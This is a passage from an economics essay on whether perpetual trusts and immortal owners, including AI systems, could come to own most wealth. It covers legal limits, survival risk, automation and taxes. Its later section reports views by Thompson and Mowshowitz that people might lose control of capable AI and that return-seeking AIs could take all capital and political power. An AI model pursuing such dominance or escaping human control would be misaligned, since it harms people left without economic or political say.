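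One 500-year trust, known as 45-10, required its trustees to pay a Unitarian charity a share of the income that rose by 1/500 each year, and to reinvest the rest. They would pay out a tenth of the income after 50 years, half after 250 and all of it after 500. If the annual return is r, the principal grows at r(1 − t/500) in year t, so over 500 years it grows about as much as it would in 250 years of full reinvestment. At 4 percent, it would become about 20,000 times as large.

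Holdeen calculated that one cent invested at 4 percent for 1,000 years would become a thousand trillion dollars, and noted that all the property in the world was worth less than one trillion. In a 1912 article he assumed that the interest rate would average 3 percent for two centuries and then gradually fall to 1 percent, though he doesn't seem to have connected the fall with the growth of such funds. He conceded that an endowment created 2,000 years earlier would not have survived, but he thought property rights had since become safe even from conquest. He cited as evidence Winchester College, an English school whose endowment he dated to 1393.

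The tax authorities spent decades trying to tax the trusts' income, but the courts ended the accumulation under a rule that a charity's accumulation must be reasonable. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had used this rule in 1964 to strike down another donor's plan to accumulate income for 400 years. The Tax Court applied that decision to two of Holdeen's trusts in 1975. In *Trust of Holdeen* (Roberts, 1979), the Pennsylvania court held that the accumulation in five trusts had been void from the day Holdeen created them. By one estimate those trusts had grown to more than $12 million. The accumulated income went to the Unitarian Universalists, because Holdeen had named their organisation to receive any income his trustees could not lawfully reinvest.

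Hardly anyone defended the original plan. Roberts noted that even the trustees didn't argue for the full terms of 500 to 1,000 years. The Unitarians wanted the income immediately, and Pennsylvania wanted the money that had already accumulated.

The trusts themselves could continue. Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest* reports that Hartwick College, a small New York college, receives about $450,000 a year from its Holdeen trust and is due a final payment of $9 million in about 2936.

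### Legal limits that replace death

The rule against perpetuities limits how long a donor can control who gets property. Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law* gives the traditional version: every interest in a trust must vest within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. An interest vests when its owner has a definite right to it. ABA Journal's *States' Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says* cites the law professor Ray Madoff as saying that, in practice, the rule limited family trusts to about 90 years. The property then passed to people who could spend it. In terms of the earlier models, the rule gave trusts a maximum lifespan, so each fortune eventually reached an heir whose patience the founder couldn't choose.

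Charities can last forever, so courts limit how much of their income they can save. If a trust must pay out all its income, its assets grow only if they rise in price. If they don't, its share of an economy growing at 2 percent a year halves about every 35 years. But Pennsylvania law counts capital gains as principal, not income, so the limit doesn't cover them. The Tax Court found that one of Holdeen's trusts grew from $218,000 in 1951 to about $400,000 in 1956, mostly by keeping such gains.

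In the United States, private foundations must also pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust* traces this requirement to the Tax Reform Act of 1969 and adds that foundations pay a 1.39 percent tax on their investment income. The payout rule makes a foundation spend like an owner with a discount rate of at least 5 percent. Without new gifts, it must earn 5 percent plus the economy's growth rate to keep its share of the economy. In the two-type economy, where the interest rate is 2.03 percent, its assets would halve about every 23 years.

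Real returns can be much higher than that. One trust subject to the payout rule grew from $1.5 million in 2010 to over $2.1 million in 2020, about 40 percent. The American economy grew by about as much in current dollars. The rule therefore doesn't force a foundation to shrink in a good decade for investors, but it makes it hard for one to grow much faster than the economy. It doesn't apply to family trusts, or to most universities and churches.

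English law has become more favourable to trusts like Thellusson's. Trusts created since 2010 can generally last for 125 years, and most private ones can reinvest their income throughout. Charities still face a limit of about 21 years on accumulation. Courts can also relax the limits on some older trusts. Law Journals describes a case in which a court extended a family trust's permitted life and lifted its limits on accumulating income, partly because the family would pay less tax.

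### American states that allow dynasty trusts

A dynasty trust holds a family's wealth for many generations. Lawrence Waggoner argues in *From Here to Eternity* (2011) that few Americans had a reason to create one before 1986, even though Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho already allowed trusts to last forever. That year Congress began to tax wealth that skips a generation, for example when it passes from grandparents to grandchildren. Each donor could exempt a certain sum, and the exemption also covered whatever that sum earned inside the trust, so a family avoided more tax the longer its trust lasted.

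States began to compete for trust business. Dukeminier and Krier (2003), in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, counted at least 17 American jurisdictions that by about 2003 had abolished the rule against perpetuities for perpetual or near-perpetual trusts. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, found that abolishing the rule increased, on average, the trust assets that a state's institutions reported.

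More states have since joined them. Minnesota lets trusts created from August 2025 last up to 500 years, and Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* says over 30 other states already allowed more than 90 years. South Dakota has no limit. Texas allows 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026*. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (2023) calls perpetual trusts a rapidly growing but vastly underreported problem.

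In many states repeal also makes it easier for a family trust to save. Courts usually apply the same time limit to private accumulation as to the trust itself, as Roberts noted when he contrasted family trusts with charities. If the limit is 500 years or no longer exists, a donor may be able to order the kind of accumulation that the Pennsylvania court refused Holdeen. But a trust that is allowed to last for centuries won't necessarily save, because most donors create dynasty trusts for their descendants, who are mortal and usually want some of the money.

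Earlier families also found ways out of arrangements meant to be permanent. Cronan compares perpetual trusts with the fee tail, an old form of English ownership that kept land within a line of descent. Lawyers eventually developed a collusive lawsuit, the common recovery, that let the current holder turn the land into ordinary property and sell it.

### A yearly risk of losing everything

These histories suggest adding a yearly risk of total loss, q, to the test of whether an immortal owner survives. The owner's expected share of the economy then grows at

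r − ρ − n − g − q

In the earlier example, an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent gained 1.03 percent a year and needed about 670 years to multiply its share by 1,000.

| Yearly risk of total loss | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 670 years | Expected share after 670 years, as a multiple of the starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.2% | 82% | 26% | 260 |
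| 0.5% | 61% | 3.5% | 35 |
| 1.03% | 36% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2% | 14% | almost 0% | 0.002 |

At a risk of 1.03 percent, the expected share stays constant, but individual outcomes differ greatly. Out of 1,000 such owners, about 999 would have nothing after 670 years and one would have 1,000 times its original share.

The table assumes that the owner ignores the risk of loss and keeps spending 1 percent of its wealth a year. An owner that gets nothing from money it loses would instead add q to its discount rate, like Yaari's consumer without annuities. The risk would then reduce its expected wealth both through the loss itself and through higher annual spending, so a risk of only about 0.5 percent would cancel its expected gain.

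An owner that lost half its assets once every 67 years, for instance to bad loans or a lawsuit, would make no progress even if it never lost everything. Thellusson's fund did worse, because costs and other losses used up almost all of its expected 5 percent return for six decades.

Splitting the money among many trusts could help, but only if they fail for different reasons. If a donor created 100 trusts and each independently faced a 0.5 percent risk, some would almost certainly survive for 670 years, and together they would come much closer to the average in the table. Holdeen had 186 agreements, but the same legal doctrine applied to every charitable accumulation in them. He chose Pennsylvania over New York in the hope of friendlier courts, but Pennsylvania's court ruled against him.

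A danger that threatens everybody's capital is less of a disadvantage to a long-term owner than one that threatens only the owner's. If a war destroyed a tenth of all capital, an owner that also lost a tenth would keep the same share of what remained. Marginal Revolution adds that when catastrophe is a serious risk, long-term savers earn a higher return for bearing it. A commenter on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* argued that the threat of nuclear war makes the coming centuries riskier than past ones for very long investments. Both could be right, because an owner must survive to benefit from the higher return.

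#### When the money survives but the plan doesn't

Courts and trustees can also change what a fund does. Blum's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* reports that a court allowed the Barnes Foundation to depart from the instructions of its founder, Barnes. The foundation's director said that Barnes had no intention of it "becoming a tomb". By 1977 the Rhodes scholarships had opened to women, a change Cecil Rhodes probably would not have approved, according to Outside the Beltway's *How Long Should the Dead Rule?*

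Politicians sometimes step in. When the trustees of the Hershey Trust, which supports a school for orphans, planned a sale that could have cost jobs in the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania's attorney general asked a court to stop it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Dangerous Precedent for Donors* objected that the trustees were only trying to get as much money as possible for the children.

Many such changes are improvements, and they needn't reduce the fund. But if the new managers spend more, the fund accumulates more slowly, just as it would under an impatient heir. A founder who wants money to compound for 500 years therefore needs about twenty generations of trustees, judges and beneficiaries to leave the plan alone.

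### How long institutions have lasted

Companies disappear much faster than 1 percent a year. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms and found that about half vanished from the records within roughly a decade, whatever their age or industry, which is a yearly rate of 6 or 7 percent. But many of these firms merged with others, and their shareholders received money or new shares. A trust that owns shares in hundreds of companies doesn't end when some of them do, so this rate greatly overstates its risk.

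Universities have done far better. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that existed by 1520 and survive in recognisable form, and about 70 of them are universities. Kerr's count leaves out the universities that failed, but the risk of failure must have been below 1 percent a year. At 1 percent, fewer than one in 150 would have lasted from 1520 until today, so Europe would have needed about 11,000 universities in 1520 for 70 to survive, and it had far fewer. If it had 200, the risk was about 0.2 percent a year.

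This is good evidence that an institution can keep its total risk well below 1 percent. It is weaker evidence that an endowment can, because a university can lose its endowment and survive. Universities also attract students, fees and new donations, which a fund that only accumulates does not.

An endowment's long survival can be a misleading guide to its risk. By 1530 many English monasteries had held their land for three or four centuries, and an estimate based on that record would have put their yearly risk of losing it low. Between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII closed all the monasteries in England and Wales, about 800, and took their property, so donors could not have protected their gifts by spreading them across several monasteries.

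### Whether the past is a fair guide

A defender of long-lived trusts could reply that the most ambitious ones were stopped by the law, not by bad luck or poor investment. Holdeen's trusts were growing when the courts intervened. Franklin's funds lasted the full 200 years despite borrowers' defaults and changing managers, and part of their shortfall came from rules that made them lend to apprentices instead of buying shares. Some modern endowments have grown quickly even while spending a good deal each year. Harvard's rose from just under $5 billion in 1990 to about $57 billion in 2025, roughly twelvefold, while the American economy grew about fivefold in current dollars. If the old limits held funds back, past failures are weaker evidence about trusts founded in South Dakota today.

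The reply is partly right. Legal limits did stop Holdeen, and a trust that faced a 0.2 percent risk and earned Harvard's returns would become very large in a few centuries. But Harvard received new gifts throughout this period, and because it is one of the most successful endowments in the world, its record overstates what a typical endowment could expect.

The limits may also return if trusts become large. Parliament changed the law three years after Thellusson's death because of how large his fund might become. The 1 percent risk in the calculation is constant, but a real fund's risk could rise as it grows and more people have a reason to tax it, sue it or share it out. Size could also lower the risk, since a rich trust can hire good lawyers and move to a state with more favorable laws. According to Madoff, banking lobbyists encouraged the repeal of the rule against perpetuities. Three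 famous cases aren't enough to show which effect is stronger.

The new dynasty trusts are too new to show whether such trusts can build up a large share of wealth. Most are less than 40 years old, and an owner whose wealth grew 1 percent a year faster than the economy would have increased its share by less than half in that time. They also start small. From 2026 a donor can exempt $15 million from the generation-skipping tax, which is about a ten-millionth of American household wealth. If its share grew 1.03 percent a year, with no losses, a trust of that size would need more than 1,300 years to own a tenth of that wealth.

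That estimate depends more on the gap between the return on capital and the growth of the economy than on the law on perpetuities. The gap after spending could perhaps widen to 3 percentage points in the automated economy for which Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have discussed such trusts. If it did, the same growth would take about 460 years, and a 1 percent yearly risk of total loss would leave an expected gain of 2 percent a year.

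## AI systems as owners that do not die or age

AI systems don't age, and a copy of one can run for as long as somebody pays for the computers. An AI owner would therefore never have to die or retire, but wages would still limit its share of consumption. In the economy with one immortal owner, that owner got only about 17 percent of consumption, because wages went to mortals. If automation cut workers' share of income to a tenth, the same owner would end up with 64 percent of consumption. If it cut their share to a hundredth, the owner would get 95 percent.

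### Who owns what an AI system manages

Computer programs already trade shares and manage savings, but the money belongs to people, companies and other organisations. No major legal system treats an AI system as a person who can own property. The American states of Idaho and Utah passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also forbid them to hold title to any property, including bank accounts.

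In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a suggestion by Guive Assadi that AI systems should have property rights, which would give them a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz thinks AIs would find it very difficult to do business without these rights, but would end up with all the capital if they had them.

For now, an AI owner would have to be a company or trust whose directors or trustees do what a program recommends. Courts and parliaments could stop it as they stopped Holdeen's trusts. But a program might keep to a founder's plan better than twenty generations of trustees would. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that it may be much easier to make an AI commit to a policy than to make a human do so. They expect more and more income to go to those who tie up their wealth in this way.

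### Replacement instead of death

Developers usually retire a model within a few years, so most AI systems have much shorter working lives than people. But a retired model can be run again if its developer keeps its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Retiring a model also doesn't have to break up a fortune, because the company or trust that owns the money can hand the account to a newer model.

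The new model then has to follow the same plan. If a successor takes over every two years, an owner that needs 670 years to multiply its share by 1,000 would go through 335 handovers. The risk of a change at each handover would have to be about 0.2 percent for the plan to have an even chance of lasting through all of them. A family with a new head every fifty years would have only 13 handovers, so the plan would have the same chance with a risk of 5 percent at each.

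A newer model might earn more but weigh the future differently, even with the same instructions. An owner could avoid this difference by running exact copies of the same model forever, but it would then be competing with investors that use better models.

Ageing matters less to an AI owner than to a human one, because an AI has no retirement to save for and, if it only owns assets, no pay to lose. But an AI that lived on its earnings would face something like old age, because newer models would undercut it. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, suggests that obsolescence could cut the value of advanced AI hardware by 20 to 30 percent a year. If a model's pay fell at a similar rate, say 25 percent a year, it would earn nine-tenths of its lifetime income in its first eight years, so even an impatient model would have a strong reason to save.

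### Copies and newcomers

If an owner runs a million copies of an AI system and collects everything they earn, the copies are part of the owner's capital and add no newcomers to the economy. If each copy kept its own earnings and nobody provided for it, every copy would be a newcomer, and together they would dilute existing fortunes as human births do. In the two-type economy where nobody dies, a founder's share halves every 135 years when the number of earners grows by 1 percent a year. If independent AIs raised that growth to 10 percent a year, the founder's share would halve every ten years.

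In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell compares robots that can do all human work to an increase in the human population. If doubling both workers and capital doubles output, wages stay the same when the two grow in proportion. Total output rises whether the new workers are people, robots that own themselves or robots that belong to someone, and only the law determines who gets their pay.

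If AIs had property rights, they might therefore come to own most of the capital between them, as Mowshowitz expects, while the constant arrival of new AIs kept any single one from dominating.

### How patient an AI owner would be

Immortality removes only the part of impatience that comes from the risk of death. An immortal can still have any discount rate, and the immortal with a 2.5 percent rate gradually lost its whole share. An AI's rate would come from its training or its instructions, and shareholders who want dividends could make even a very patient system spend quickly.

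In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel argued that selection would solve this problem for patient owners. Patel expected the AIs, or firms using AIs, that care most about growing to end up owning most of the economy. Imas replied that people rarely want wealth for its own sake and that, once comfortable, they want admiration, as when the great industrialists of the past built libraries. Trammell thought some rich people had always wanted to accumulate without limit, but their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas had no answer to the claim that a few such exceptions would be enough.

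Patel's argument is right about the direction, since it is close to Becker's theorem, but it gives little indication of the speed. If all owners earn the same return, an AI with a discount rate 1 percentage point lower than another AI's needs about 70 years to double its relative wealth.

Patience is also not enough if the owner takes the wrong risks. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 50 percent or lose 40 percent each year. It gains 5 percent on average, but an owner who puts everything into it has only 90 percent of the original sum after one good year and one bad year. If the owner instead keeps a quarter of its wealth in the investment and the rest in cash, its wealth typically grows by about 0.6 percent a year. A quarter is the share given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same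 rate and has the same investments to choose from, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run.

### What happens when wages shrink

Young people today invest part of their wages for retirement, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. Trammell and Patel describe this as the main way wealth now passes between generations, and they argue that it will fail under full automation, by which they mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn high wages, but almost all income would go to owners of capital. A child's wealth would then depend on how much her parents owned and how much they passed on. If a family spent its fortune, its descendants could never earn it back.

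Trammell and Patel cite a 2012 paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, which modelled a milder version. In their model, machines replace young, unskilled workers but make older, skilled workers more productive. The young earn less, so they save less and spend less on training. The next generation starts work in an economy with less capital and skill, which lowers its wages further. Each generation can be worse off than the one before until the decline eventually stops. Sachs and Kotlikoff also showed that a government could prevent this and make every generation better off by taxing the older generation's gains and giving the money to the young.

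In the two-period economy, saving depends on wages, because the old save nothing and the young save about a third of their wages on average, whatever the interest rate. The young save 22 percent of output if wages are two-thirds of income, but only 3 percent if wages are a tenth. Capital then becomes so scarce that the interest rate rises from 3.1 to 11.8 percent a year. An immortal owner with a discount rate of 1 percent could multiply its share by 1,000 in about 70 years, because almost nobody else would be saving.

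That case is extreme because everyone in the two-period economy spends everything before dying. The table shows the same immortal owner, with a discount rate of 1 percent, in the Blanchard–Yaari economy, where people don't run down their savings as they age. The two types of mortals are the same as before. They can borrow freely and have a death rate of 2 percent.

| Capital share of income before depreciation | Interest rate while the owner is small | Least time for its share to grow 1,000-fold | Its final share of consumption |
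|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 2.03% | 670 years | 17% |
| 70% | 2.53% | 450 years | 35% |
| 80% | 2.68% | 410 years | 46% |
| 90% | 2.84% | 375 years | 64% |
| 99% | 2.98% | 350 years | 95% |

In every row, the owner's saving eventually brings the interest rate down to 1 percent. For every £100 of wages, capital then earns about £8 after depreciation in the first row, £150 in the fourth and £1,650 in the last. The owner gets all of this, plus £10 in interest from impatient mortals. Its share of consumption rises because the mortals' wages become small compared with the income from capital.

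The time the immortal owner needs changes much less. With no growth, mortals alone can't keep the interest rate above 3 percent, the patient type's discount rate plus its death rate, so the immortal owner gains at most 2 percent a year, however much of the work machines do. Rapid growth wouldn't change this either, because if every owner earned 30 percent a year, the wealth of the immortal's rivals would also grow much faster.

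Higher returns for the largest owners would make more difference. In the fourth row, an owner who earned 2 percentage points more than everyone else would need only about 180 years. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep such an advantage, partly because they can invest in private companies, which held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. But in the Patel interview, Trammell guessed that ordinary people would find it easier to invest in the whole economy in the long run.

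### A smaller share of a larger income

Workers could get a smaller share of income and still become richer. Trammell gives an example in which output is

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. In this model, machines can produce everything without people, but they still make people somewhat more productive. If A, B and L are all 1, then with one unit of capital the wage is 2 and workers get half of all income. With 10,000 units, the wage is 101 and workers get 1 percent.

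Wages don't have to rise. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, more robots need not change the wage. If land or other natural resources are also scarce, each extra robot lowers it. Wages can also fall towards zero if owners move their capital out of tools for human workers and into factories that need no workers. Trammell concludes that we can't tell from theory alone which will happen.

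The immortal owner's saving could raise wages a great deal. When the capital share is 90 percent, the economy in the table ends up with so much more capital that wages are about 11 times as high as they would be without the owner. Mortals get only 36 percent of consumption, but they consume more than twice as much as they would if they had the whole economy to themselves. (This assumes that the capital share stays at 90 percent however much capital there is.)

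### How far capital will replace labour

Albrecht doubts that labour's share will fall to almost nothing. It could if people had no comparative advantage in any task. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour income forever, while always earning enough to cover depreciation and the return savers require. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, each additional machine must earn at least 33 percent, no matter how many already exist. Albrecht thinks accumulation could instead stop when capital's share reaches 70 or 80 percent.

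Trammell and Patel also cite a depreciation rate of 30 percent a year for the chips that run AI, but they expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent. Albrecht's figure may be too high for the economy as a whole, since buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. But his doubts matter less for the immortal owner's share of consumption than for Trammell and Patel's prediction. At a capital share of 70 or 80 percent, the owner would still get 35 to 46 percent of consumption, more than twice what it would get at a capital share of one-third.

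People may also keep paying for human work because a human does it. Imas described to Patel an experiment in which participants bid real money for an art print and offered much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they heard that there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its extra value, while the AI print was worth about the same as before. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson similarly predicts that human art will become more valuable as AI art becomes common.

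Trammell replies that new goods keep appearing. People have found many other things to buy since the Middle Ages, when an observer in Mongolia might have expected them to get enough yurts, yogurt and horses and then spend all their extra money on singers. Singers still get a negligible share of spending. He expects the same with automated goods but admits that it might not happen.

The disagreement is hard to settle with economic models because their results depend so much on their assumptions. In the baseline model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for example, AI replaces people in some tasks but raises wages overall, because the model treats AI and labour as complements in the economy as a whole. Imas said that economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to choose between such assumptions.

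### Whether property rights would last

All these calculations assume that the law protects the owner for centuries. Thompson finds it odd that AI could do everything people do and still remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. He considers it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI. If people kept control, he expects that ideas about property would change considerably as goods became abundant.

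Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks the premises leave out the main problem. Trammell and Patel assume that people own the capital, can make sensible decisions about it and live under a government that can enforce taxes. If AIs could own capital, he argues, the ones instructed to seek the highest return would end up with all of it. People who no longer had economic or military power would probably not control the government either.

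Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what follows if growth comes from capital. They think democracy could survive if ordinary people keep some power to cause harm and therefore a say in how laws are made. Mowshowitz agrees with Jan Kulveit, another critic, that this power would disappear too. Trammell has since given the critics some support by telling Patel that rules reserving political decisions for humans are probably temporary, because political systems run by AI will tend to win if they are much more efficient.

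Mowshowitz's objection is strong against any forecast that today's investors will own the distant future, but weaker against the comparison in the table, which doesn't depend on whether the immortal owner is a human, a trust or an AI. If the owner is an AI, its share in the last row is 95 percent, which would leave little for people even if the AI obeyed the law.

### Much longer human lives

Medicine could also produce owners who don't age. If people stopped ageing but still died from accidents and infections at the rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, about 0.1 percent a year, adult life would last 1,000 years on average. If the birth rate fell as far as the death rate, patient people would get about 95 percent of consumption in the two-type economy. If births stayed at 1 percent of the population a year, they would get about 65 percent.

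The effect of longer lives therefore depends heavily on how many children people have. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, greater longevity makes people save more for retirement and have fewer children, which would strengthen the patient type's position. But people in that model retire, whereas someone who never aged could keep working if there was work to do.

If only a few people stopped ageing, each would resemble the immortal owner and have about an even chance of living the 670 years it takes for their wealth to grow a thousandfold. If everyone stopped ageing, everyone would be saving for the distant future, so neither people nor an AI would gain much from a long life.

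Longer lives would also delay inheritance. If people lived to 150 and had children at 30, their children would inherit at 120. In an economy without wages, those children could spend most of their lives with almost nothing unless their parents gave them money much earlier. Trammell and Patel think parents may well give earlier to prevent this.

### Taxes and endowments in place of death

Trammell and Patel favour heavy taxes on large inheritances. They argue that people care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and that around half of what people leave is money they hadn't planned to leave. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. Mowshowitz objects that there would be no inheritances to tax if rich people and AIs didn't die.

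A government could still tax an owner as if it had died. Germany does this to family foundations, which pay inheritance tax every 30 years as if their wealth had passed to two children. In the first row of the table, a levy of about 27 percent every 30 years would be enough to stop the immortal owner from gaining on everyone else. With a capital share of 90 percent, the levy would have to be about 42 percent.

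A yearly tax on capital income does more harm when workers depend on an immortal's saving. Albrecht objects, as Mankiw did, that such a tax shrinks the capital stock and so lowers wages. In the earlier example without borrowing, workers lost very little from a 20 percent tax once they received the revenue. With a capital share of 90 percent instead of one-third, the same tax would cut wages by 31 percent and leave workers about 6 percent worse off even after they received the revenue.

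Trammell and Patel accept that such taxes would reduce growth more than they do today, but still support them because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality. They also worry that owners would move their capital abroad. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after about ten years at 5 percent interest, or after one year at 100 percent. An effective tax would therefore need international agreement.

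In a note added after publication, they say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. Mowshowitz replies that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense, so such a tax would fall only on people.

#### Endowments for newcomers

Governments could also give newcomers the wealth that wages no longer provide. Trammell and Patel suggest a "baby bonus". The economist Thomas Piketty has proposed giving everyone 60 percent of average wealth at age 25, as he explains in the Roosevelt Institute's *Capital in the 2020s (with Thomas Piketty)* (2023).

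Suppose that wages have disappeared, everyone earns the same return, and 2 percent of mortals die and are replaced each year. Without endowments, newcomers have nothing, and the immortal owner's share of wealth and consumption tends to 100 percent. Giving each newcomer 60 percent of average wealth would cost 1.2 percent of all wealth a year. If a flat wealth tax at that rate paid for the endowments, the owner's share would settle at 58 percent of wealth and 26 percent of consumption. With an endowment of 10 percent of average wealth, the owner would still have 93 percent of wealth and more than three-quarters of consumption.

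Endowments of this size limit the owner's share of wealth about as well as wages do now, because every newcomer again arrives with something of her own. They would also slow growth, because mortals spend their wealth faster than the immortal owner does. If growth came only from saving, the larger endowment would eventually lower annual growth by 1.2 percentage points. If the owner could earn a return 1 percentage point higher than everybody else's, its share of wealth would settle at 70 percent instead of 58.

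Imas told Patel that people endowed with shares have property rights, whereas people who depend on a monthly payment are at the mercy of whoever is in power. But a government would have to choose which companies' shares to hand out, and those companies might fail.

#### Minimum spending rules

Trammell and Patel also consider extending to individuals a payout rule like the one American foundations already face. They call the 5 percent minimum "close to meaningless" in a fully automated economy, since interest rates would be so much higher. A foundation that earned 30 percent and spent 5 percent would grow quickly, but if everyone else also earned 30 percent, its share of wealth would depend on how its spending rate compared with theirs. With log utility, the patient mortals in the table spend 3 percent of their wealth a year whatever the interest rate, so the wealth of a foundation that had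 to spend 5 percent would shrink relative to theirs by 2 percent a year.

A spending rule could therefore work even when returns are high, as long as it forced the most patient owners to spend at least as fast as others. Defining spending is harder, because an owner could call a research laboratory consumption and keep the profits from its discoveries. Mowshowitz fears the opposite, that owners would obey the rule by wasting enormous resources on things nobody wants.
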